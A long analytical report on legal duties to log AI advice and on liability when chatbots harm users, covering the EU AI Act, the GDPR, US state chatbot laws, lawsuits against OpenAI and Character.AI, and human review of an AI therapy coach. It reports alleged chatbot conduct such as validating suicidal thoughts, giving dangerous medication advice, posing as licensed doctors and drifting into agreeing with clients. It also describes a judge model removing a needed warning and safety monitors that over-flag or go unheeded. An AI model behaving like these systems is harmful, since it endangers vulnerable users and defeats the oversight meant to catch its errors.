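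If a company launches a high-risk system before the duties start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, unless the system is intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether replacing its model would count as a significant design change. If it does, few advice systems will stay exempt for long, because providers now replace their models every few months.

### Which advice systems are high-risk?

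A general chatbot that answers questions about antidepressants, pensions or tenancy disputes does not obviously fall into either category. Annex III doesn't mention advice as such. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) sets out the four uses in the area of essential services:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services
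- evaluating people's creditworthiness
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- handling emergency calls and deciding which emergency patients to treat first

The last of these would cover a hospital system that ranks arriving patients, but probably not a chatbot that tells someone at home to ring their doctor.

A general chatbot could still be classified as high-risk because of its other possible uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) looks at how the provider presents the system in its instructions, terms and marketing. If the provider offers it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes it.

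On that reading, a chatbot that millions of people ask about their health might need logs because a bank could use it to score borrowers. This would be an odd way to protect those people, and companies could avoid the requirement by rewriting their product descriptions. The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

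A credit tool is a much clearer case. BankGPT, the fictional mortgage assistant, would not be high-risk if it only explained how fixed and variable rates differ. It probably would be if it also asked for a customer's income and debts and estimated whether they could repay a loan. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the draft as covering any system that evaluates creditworthiness, whatever else it does, so adding a chat window to a scoring tool would not change its status. The list makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people, as a credit score does.

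DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that banks already face strict rules on such models and must now meet the Act's requirements alongside those rules. Investment and pension advice, by contrast, does not appear in Annex III.

Medical software becomes high-risk under a separate test, which has two conditions, according to the European Commission. The system must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law must require an outside body to assess that product. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment. An app sold to help patients manage their antidepressants would probably meet both conditions.

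The same app sold as a "wellbeing companion" might not be a medical device, even if it gave identical answers. In the medical version, a judge model that checks drafts for danger would probably be a safety component, even if a separate vendor supplied it as a remote service, because its purpose is to prevent harm to health. In the wellbeing version, the same judge would be outside these rules.

Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the Act's duties add to the medical device rules rather than replace them. The July amendment could reduce the overlap somewhat, because it lets the Commission limit a requirement where product law already gives equivalent protection. It is not yet known whether this will affect logging for medical software.

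### Notices that the user is talking to AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and most of it has been in force since 2 August 2026. According to Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, providers must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction.

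A support app can meet this duty with one line on its opening screen, even if it then rewrites a third of its answers without telling anyone. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists direct communication with a person as one of the conditions for the rule to apply. A judge model communicates only with other software, so the user has no separate right to know that it exists.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that other software can detect it. Systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The requirement doesn't help the user in the antidepressant case either, because the draft and the revision would carry the same mark.

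Article 50 requires deployers to tell people something about how software assesses them in one situation, when it uses emotion recognition. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The deployer of an app that detects distress from the sound of someone's voice would therefore have to tell users, but not if the app detected it from typed words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, is meant to make authorities apply these rules consistently.

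### Rights to an explanation

The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of decisions, though not of advice. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it.

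A customer could use this right if a bank refused them a mortgage based on BankGPT's assessment. The user in the antidepressant case could not, because the app only gave advice and the user decided what to do. Selling the app as a medical device wouldn't change that, since Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027, and systems launched before then are exempt until their design changes. As a result, probably no one can successfully use the right before December 2027.

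Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has precedence. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

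In the leading case on that right, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the credit company had reached its assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision.

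The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Dun & Bradstreet had objected on grounds of trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

If the credit tool is a language model, the company could rerun the assessment with a higher income or a smaller debt and report what changed, but only if it has kept the original prompt and the exact version of the model. Using the model's own stated reasons instead would be risky because they may be invented. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should equip people to challenge a decision effectively, and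 an invented reason would not do that.

### Can the user ask for the draft?

The GDPR's general right of access is more useful for advice, because it applies even when no one has taken a decision. A person can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. The user's own messages are plainly personal data. It is less clear whether the rejected draft is too, and two rulings of the Court of Justice support different answers.

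In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), it had held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in that analysis were.

The antidepressant draft contains both kinds of material, since it refers to the user's recovery and gives general information about withdrawal. The user has a good argument for seeing all of it, because the model wrote it to them about their own situation. The argument for seeing the judge's verdict is weaker, because "Warns the client and tells them what to do" criticises the first model's writing. But the company could equally well describe the verdict as a judgement about what this particular user should read.

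The GDPR's right of access covers only data the company still holds. The regulation doesn't require an advice app to create a log, and its storage limitation principle prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A company that deletes every draft within seconds can therefore answer an access request truthfully without producing any drafts.

### California and the other states

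In the United States, the most specific rules are state laws on chatbots that people use for companionship. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law would probably apply to the support app. It would not apply to BankGPT, because it excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service.

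The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publish the details on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI. In long conversations, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

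From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols. It contains no personal information, and the office publishes the data. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be counting referrals.

A count of referrals is a poor measure of how well the protocol works. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the software raised many false alarms. An operator whose software missed every crisis would report zero. An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It also required regular audits by an independent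 third party. The enacted law requires neither the audits nor those two counts.

Other states have adopted similar duties. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), an April overview by the law firm Orrick, lists an Oregon law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual filings, crisis referrals and notices that the user is talking to AI. A Washington law with the same start date requires notices and protections for minors. Nebraska and Idaho have passed broader safety and transparency laws that take effect in July 2027. New York has required crisis protocols and regular notices since November 2025. Of these five states, the overview mentions regular filings only for Oregon, and it doesn't mention a duty to arrange independent audits for any of them.

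Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots encourages record-keeping but doesn't require it. A company gains a defence against certain claims if it files a safety policy with the state, follows that policy, and keeps documentation, including on the underlying model, the training data and its efforts to keep the chatbot accurate and safe. These records describe the system as a whole, so they wouldn't show that the app had removed a warning from one person's answer.

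### Financial advisers and brokers

Registered financial firms kept records of individual messages long before chatbots existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive about their business for at least three years. Its Rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep written communications about their recommendations and advice for five years.

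Both rules apply no matter who or what wrote the message. If a broker's chatbot recommends a fund to a customer, the recommendation is the broker's communication, and the broker has to keep a record of it. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, told firms in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. These suggestions create no new legal duty, but a firm that ignored them would have trouble showing an examiner how it supervised its chatbot.

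It is unclear whether a firm must keep a rejected draft. The rule for advisers covers advice "proposed to be given", which seems to describe a draft. But the rule applies to communications that the adviser sent or received, and a draft that passes between two programs on the firm's own servers may not count as either. The argument for keeping the draft is stronger if an outside vendor runs the judge model, because the firm has then sent the draft to another company.

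Brokers must also store their electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a time-stamped audit trail that shows each change or deletion and who made it. Like a hash chain, either method protects only what the firm has recorded, so if the software saves only the rewritten answer, the audit trail will not show that it was changed.

EU law comes closer to requiring a reason. An investment firm that advises a retail client must give them a suitability report explaining how the advice fits their needs and circumstances. A client could compare the report with the advice and notice that something was missing. But the report covers only why the firm recommended an investment, so it would not explain why the firm's software changed the wording of a risk warning.

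These duties apply to regulated firms. If someone asks a general chatbot the same question about a pension, and its provider isn't registered as a broker or adviser, no financial regulator requires the provider to keep the answer.

### Medical records and audit logs

Healthcare providers keep two kinds of record, the medical record and the audit log. The medical record contains what clinicians found, what they decided and what they told the patient. In the UK, the General Medical Council expects doctors to record the information they share with patients and any decision to take no action. The audit log shows who opened or changed the record, and when. In the United States, the federal privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. State laws mostly determine how long clinics must keep medical records.

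Suppose a clinic ran the support app and saved the conversation to the patient's file. The medical record would contain the answer without the warning, and the audit log would show that the app added the answer at 21:04. An investigator could read both and still not know that there had been a warning, because the judge removed it before the record was created.

NoteAssist, a fictional tool, drafts visit summaries. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and the signed note becomes the medical record. If the doctor deleted a follow-up appointment by mistake, only a saved copy of the original draft would show that it had been there. Hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to keep these drafts.

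HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer apps, so its rules usually don't apply when a person at home asks a consumer chatbot about their medication. California requires clinics to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a human. The label isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

### Duties and gaps

The table summarizes these rules. A dash means that they impose no specific duty, though a company may still have to preserve records for a lawsuit.

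| Setting | Keep the delivered answer | Keep the draft | Keep the reason for a change | Tell the user it is AI | Tell the user about a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, EU | — | — | — | Yes, unless obvious | — |
| Credit tool, EU, from December 2027 | Probably, for at least six months | Possibly, as part of the log | Possibly, as part of the log | Yes | — |
| Medical device software, EU, from August 2028 | Probably, for at least six months | Possibly, as part of the log | Possibly, as part of the log | Yes, unless obvious | — |
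| Companion chatbot, California | — | — | — | If it could pass for human, and always for known minors | — |
| Registered broker or adviser, US | Three years for brokers, five for advisers | Unclear | — | — | — |
| Clinic, US | If it becomes part of the medical record | — | — | In California, unless a professional reviewed the message | — |

The gaps give companies a reason to keep fewer records, because a company that routinely deletes drafts before any dispute arises has none to hand over. Some companies will keep drafts anyway, because a draft can also show that the software worked properly. But companies whose checks remove things that users needed to read have the most to gain from deleting drafts.

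## Who is legally liable when the advice does harm?

Most countries have no specific law on harmful AI advice, so people who sue rely mainly on older rules about careless statements, defective products, deceptive selling and unlicensed practice. Courts have decided very few of these claims. Deleting a draft can make a claim harder to prove, but it does not remove the company's liability.

### What a claimant must prove

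The table sets out the four routes and the difficulty each would raise in the antidepressant case.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty in the antidepressant case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed the user a duty of care and carelessly gave false or misleading information; the user reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss | Nothing in the delivered answer was false |
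| Defective product | The app is a product, its design or lack of warnings made it unsafe, and this caused the injury | The company may say that it provides a service |
| Consumer deception | The company's claims about the app were likely to mislead ordinary customers | The company may never have promised sound medical advice |
| Unlicensed practice | The company did something that only a licensed professional may do, or implied that it had a licence | The rewritten answer contained no medical advice |

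An injured person normally has to prove each point on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the point is more likely than not to be true. A state that sues over deception usually doesn't have to show that a particular customer was hurt.

All four routes fit the case badly because the fault was an omission. The user could argue that a warm reply to a question about staying off the tablets was misleading without a warning. They might do better to claim ordinary negligence in how the company designed its check, since that claim requires neither a false statement nor a product.

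### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia, shows how the first route works. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused.

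The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The chatbot's answer was misleading, as an airline employee had already admitted by email. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance on it was reasonable, since customers have no reason to think one part of a website is less trustworthy than another. The loss was the difference between the fares, which the tribunal put at C$650.88.

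Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the claimant, Moffatt, did not have to find out who had built it.

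The evidence was simple because Moffatt had a screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Its defence based on contract terms failed because it did not produce them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline.

Small claims decisions don't bind other courts, and this case involved a plainly wrong statement and an easily calculated loss. The decision is still a good guide to how a court might treat a deployer that blames its own software.

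### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The big advantage of a product liability claim is that, under strict liability, claimants have to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that product liability traditionally covers tangible goods, not services. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

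The leading ruling on this question concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The claims against the company's founders and Google also survived, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

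This ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026. The settlement meant that no jury tested the allegations and no appeal court reviewed the line between design and expression in this case.

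The distinction between expression and design could help the user in the antidepressant case. A wrong sentence about withdrawal looks like expression, but a check that removes warnings from drafts is part of the app's design.

Claimants can also prove negligence, which avoids the question of whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog.

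Another unsettled defence is Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that it doesn't protect OpenAI, because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. This seems right for text that a model composes, though a company might have a better argument when its chatbot repeats someone else's web page.

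### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's death. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions. They also argue that a safer design was available. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI claims in its defence that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

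The main court order so far is procedural. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other suits on 3 February and paused them until a judge took over the group. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

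On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, help with violence and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida brought a similar case in June.

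OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The second point is true but may not help much against a deception claim, which depends on what the company told customers. The states will have a harder case if OpenAI said its product was imperfect as clearly as it said the product was safe.

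Several private suits concern medical advice specifically. All the following are allegations:

- Scott Winters, a pastor, says that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, gave him a recovery plan and told him that worrying symptoms were not serious. In July 2025, he nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs, which ArentFox Schiff reports that his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the advice.
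- David Rosenthal, from Washington state, says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was hospitalised with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
- The family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, says that ChatGPT recommended drugs and amounts to him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).
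- The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The epilepsy case most resembles the antidepressant case, but its central allegation fits existing law more easily because ChatGPT allegedly gave positive instructions. Besides money, Winters wants the court to order fixed refusals to diagnose or treat, and a pause of ChatGPT's health product until independent auditors have examined it.

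A widow sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also had to answer a free speech defence. The argument about knowledge would be weaker in a medical case, where the person at risk is the user.

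### Logs and safety flags as evidence

A flag in a company's records can show that the company knew about a danger. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents many of the families, says that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged the killer's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The families allege that a safety team reviewed the account and urged the company to tell the police, but that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), later suits allege that executives responsible for public relations made that decision. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions. It accepts that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

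A company can't protect itself from lawsuits by not monitoring conversations, because the absence of a flag can also count against it. According to FindLaw, Winters alleges that his conversations never set off an internal alarm or received human review. His lawyers can use this to argue that the product was badly designed, just as the Tumbler Ridge families can use the flag to argue that OpenAI ignored a warning.

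In the antidepressant case, the outcome could depend on the log. Suppose the user persuades a court that there is a 60% chance they would have called the prescriber if they had read the warning. In the invented test described earlier, the judge model accounted for about four in five of the missing warnings. Without the saved draft, the chance that the check prevented the call is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, just short of "more likely than not". With the draft, it is certain that the check removed the warning, so the chance is 60%. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and one that considered the two questions separately might decide both in the user's favour. But without the draft, the company could still dispute that the check removed the warning.

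### Laws that tie advice to a licence

US states reserve medicine, psychotherapy and similar work for people with a licence. In many of the suits over medical advice, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows how a private claimant can use these laws. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his religious delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025, and that it advised him on nerve pain and medication. Under a California rule known as negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

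- The defendant broke a law.
- Breaking it caused the injury.
- The law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The law was meant to protect people like the claimant.

The company can rebut the presumption by proving that it took due care. The first step may be the hardest for Lines, because a court would have to decide that software can practise medicine, or that its maker does so through the software. Nobody needs a licence to publish a health book or website that discusses nerve pain. But a chatbot responds to one person's symptoms and medication, which is much closer to what a doctor does.

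Lines also relies on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which extends existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither their advertising nor their chatbots may imply that the advice comes from a licensed human professional. Licensing boards can enforce the law. But it took effect on 1 January 2026, nine months after Lines was injured, so it looks like weak support for his claim. It also regulates how a chatbot presents itself, so a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can give terrible medical advice without violating it.

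In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a licence number. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company responds that the app tells users that the characters are not real people and that everything they say should be treated as fiction. A court will have to decide whether that general disclaimer outweighs a chatbot's explicit claim to be licensed.

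Some states have stricter rules for therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's 2025 law, AB 406, bars companies from offering AI as a provider of professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Colorado took up AI therapy in 2026 with HB26-1195.

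These laws are easier to enforce than a standard of good advice, because a regulator can often tell from a product's description that it offers therapy. For the same reason, a company may be able to avoid them by calling its app a wellbeing companion, as with the medical device rules. The laws may also stop some people from getting help that is better than nothing, since a licensed therapist can be expensive or have a long waiting list.

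### California's AB 316

California has also barred the argument that Air Canada seemed to make. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the antidepressant case, AB 316 would prevent the deployer from escaping liability by arguing that the judge model removed the warning autonomously. The deployer could still argue that the omission didn't cause the relapse, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly to blame. The claimant would also still have to prove the rest of the case, so the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

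### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has largely settled the question that Garcia left open. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Member states must apply it, through their own laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update after the 2026 date can bring a product under the new directive.

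A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a relapse into depression could count. Purely financial losses don't count, so a customer who took BankGPT's bad mortgage advice would need another legal basis for a claim.

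The directive also helps claimants get records. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove because the case is technically complex.

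Suppose the support app had launched in January 2027. The user gives the court their message, the delivered answer and a psychiatrist's opinion that a warning was necessary. The court orders the company to produce the draft and the judge model's verdict. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the company deleted both within seconds, it may argue that it has nothing to disclose, and the user would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The directive therefore penalizes a company more clearly for withholding evidence than for not keeping it.

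Companies could also argue that their model's advice is like the text of a book. According to the directive's introductory text, information, such as the content of e-books, is not itself a product. The better answer is that the fault lies in the software that generates or edits the advice, but national courts, and probably the EU's Court of Justice, will have to decide when harmful advice is a software defect and when it is only information.

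### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a provider and a deployer can't take away an injured user's claim, but it can determine which company finally pays. The deployer might get the provider to agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. More often, a large provider has the bargaining power to cap its own liability and require the deployer to follow its usage policy. OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, advised companies that build patient services on models like OpenAI's to check their products against both the policy and health care law.

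Suppose the support app's company pays its model provider $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. A user wins $3 million from the app's company. If the provider pays up to its cap and an insurer pays $1 million, the app's company still owes $1.8 million. A small company might go bankrupt, and the user would then want to sue the provider directly. The cap would not bind the user, but the user would have to prove a separate case against the provider.

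Insurance may not cover the claim. A general liability policy might exclude professional advice, and a policy for professional mistakes might cover only human professionals. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Without the insurer's $1 million, the company behind the app in the example would owe $2.8 million. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organisations to check that their policies cover product liability claims over AI, and to negotiate indemnities from vendors.

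The EU directive prevents companies from using contract terms to limit their liability to the injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. A vendor that supplies only the judge model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

### Does an added check raise or lower liability?

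Some companies may fear that using a judge model will create new liability. The model's verdicts are evidence of what the company knew, as in the Tumbler Ridge claims. Using one also shows that checking was technically possible, which helps a claimant argue that the company should have checked more carefully. And the check itself can do harm, as in the antidepressant case.

US law also has a rule about negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a safety task, even with no duty to do so, can be liable for doing it carelessly if their carelessness increased the danger or the injured person relied on them. Lines uses this rule against Altman personally, alleging that he took over the safety work on GPT-4o and cut it from months to days. The user of the support app couldn't easily claim to have relied on a check they didn't know existed, but they could argue that it increased the danger by removing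 the warning.

A company that adds a check after an accident may worry that it is admitting the old version was unsafe. California doesn't let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has held that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability.

Adding a check should prevent some injuries, and a company can't be liable for injuries that don't happen. A well-tested check is also evidence of reasonable care. A company without one has to explain why it relied on training alone when it knew that trained models sometimes fail. Claimants such as Winters already point to missing safeguards.

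A rough calculation suggests that the check usually lowers liability if it works. Suppose an app without a check gives 100 seriously harmful answers a year, and five of them (5%) lead to successful claims. A check stops 80 of the harmful answers but causes five new ones by removing warnings, leaving 25. Even if the log doubles the chance of a successful claim to 10%, the company faces only two or three successful claims a year. The chance would have to rise to 20% for the company to face five again.

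The result changes if the check causes many errors of its own, or if nobody responds to the dangers it flags. If the check stopped only 10 of the 100 harmful answers and caused five new ones, the same doubling would leave the company with nine or ten successful claims instead of five.

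## Can human reviewers answer for what the system says?

A safety flag helps only if someone responds to it, and companies often name a human reviewer as the last safeguard. That reviewer may also be the easiest person to blame if the advice does harm, because their name is on the approval. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could have known and changed beforehand.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can know in time | What the reviewer can change before harm |
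|---|---|---|
| A person approves every answer | The user's message and the proposed answer, plus the rejected draft if the screen shows it | Anything in the answer, if they have time to read it properly |
| Software alerts a person to some conversations | What happened in the flagged conversations, usually after the user has read some of the answers | Later answers and the user's care, if they open the alert quickly |
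| A person reads a sample afterwards | Patterns across many conversations | Answers to future users, but rarely the answer they are reading |

In the antidepressant case, an approver could have restored the warning in seconds if they saw the rejected draft or noticed that something was missing. The app rated the message as low risk, so it probably would not have sent an alert. Someone reading a small random sample would probably have missed the conversation. If they had seen it the next morning, they could still have helped, since low mood can take weeks to return, but the next morning may be too late for a suicidal user.

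### Grow Therapy's coaching tool

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, combines alerts with samples to supervise its AI coach, which supports clients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes this supervision over about ten months and 352,649 conversations.

Each message from a client goes to two models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If the safety model flags a mild concern, the system checks on the client, for example by asking someone who describes fights at home whether they feel safe there. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides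 whether the client may use the coach again.

Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off. They can judge an alert much better than a stranger could, because they know the client and can phone them. But a therapist who is asleep when the alert arrives can't act until morning, and the paper doesn't report how many alerts went out or how quickly therapists opened them.

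After each conversation, another model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection. They give priority to safety alerts and read a larger share of the conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long, plus a random sample of the rest.

These clinicians found two faults. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations without good reason, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in disputes instead of helping them examine their own part. The model's input included much of the earlier conversation, and its replies reflected more of the client's point of view with each turn, so the company shortened the model's memory. A person who reads whole conversations is well suited to finding gradual faults like this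 one.

Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked but give no figures for either. They had no comparison group, so the paper can't show that the clinicians' reading made the coach safer. Clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but a model did the scoring, and writing in a diary might also improve people's mood. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

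The clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had flagged as in the others. The scores can therefore help reviewers decide what to read first, but most of the bad conversations could still be among those nobody reads. If the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 8% of the flagged ones and 2% of the others are bad, then 80 bad conversations are flagged and 180 are not. At these rates, the model would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to capture half of the bad ones.

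### Does reading everything fail?

Scult and colleagues argue that making a clinician review every output fails at scale and may even reduce safety, because there is too much to read and people are bad at watching for rare errors.

The amount of reading looks manageable, at least for this company. Its coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. If each took five minutes to read, 16 clinicians reading for six hours a day could read almost all of them. Therapists could also read their own clients' conversations. More than half of the 25,000 therapists have at least one client who uses the coach, and they would average fewer than three conversations a month each.

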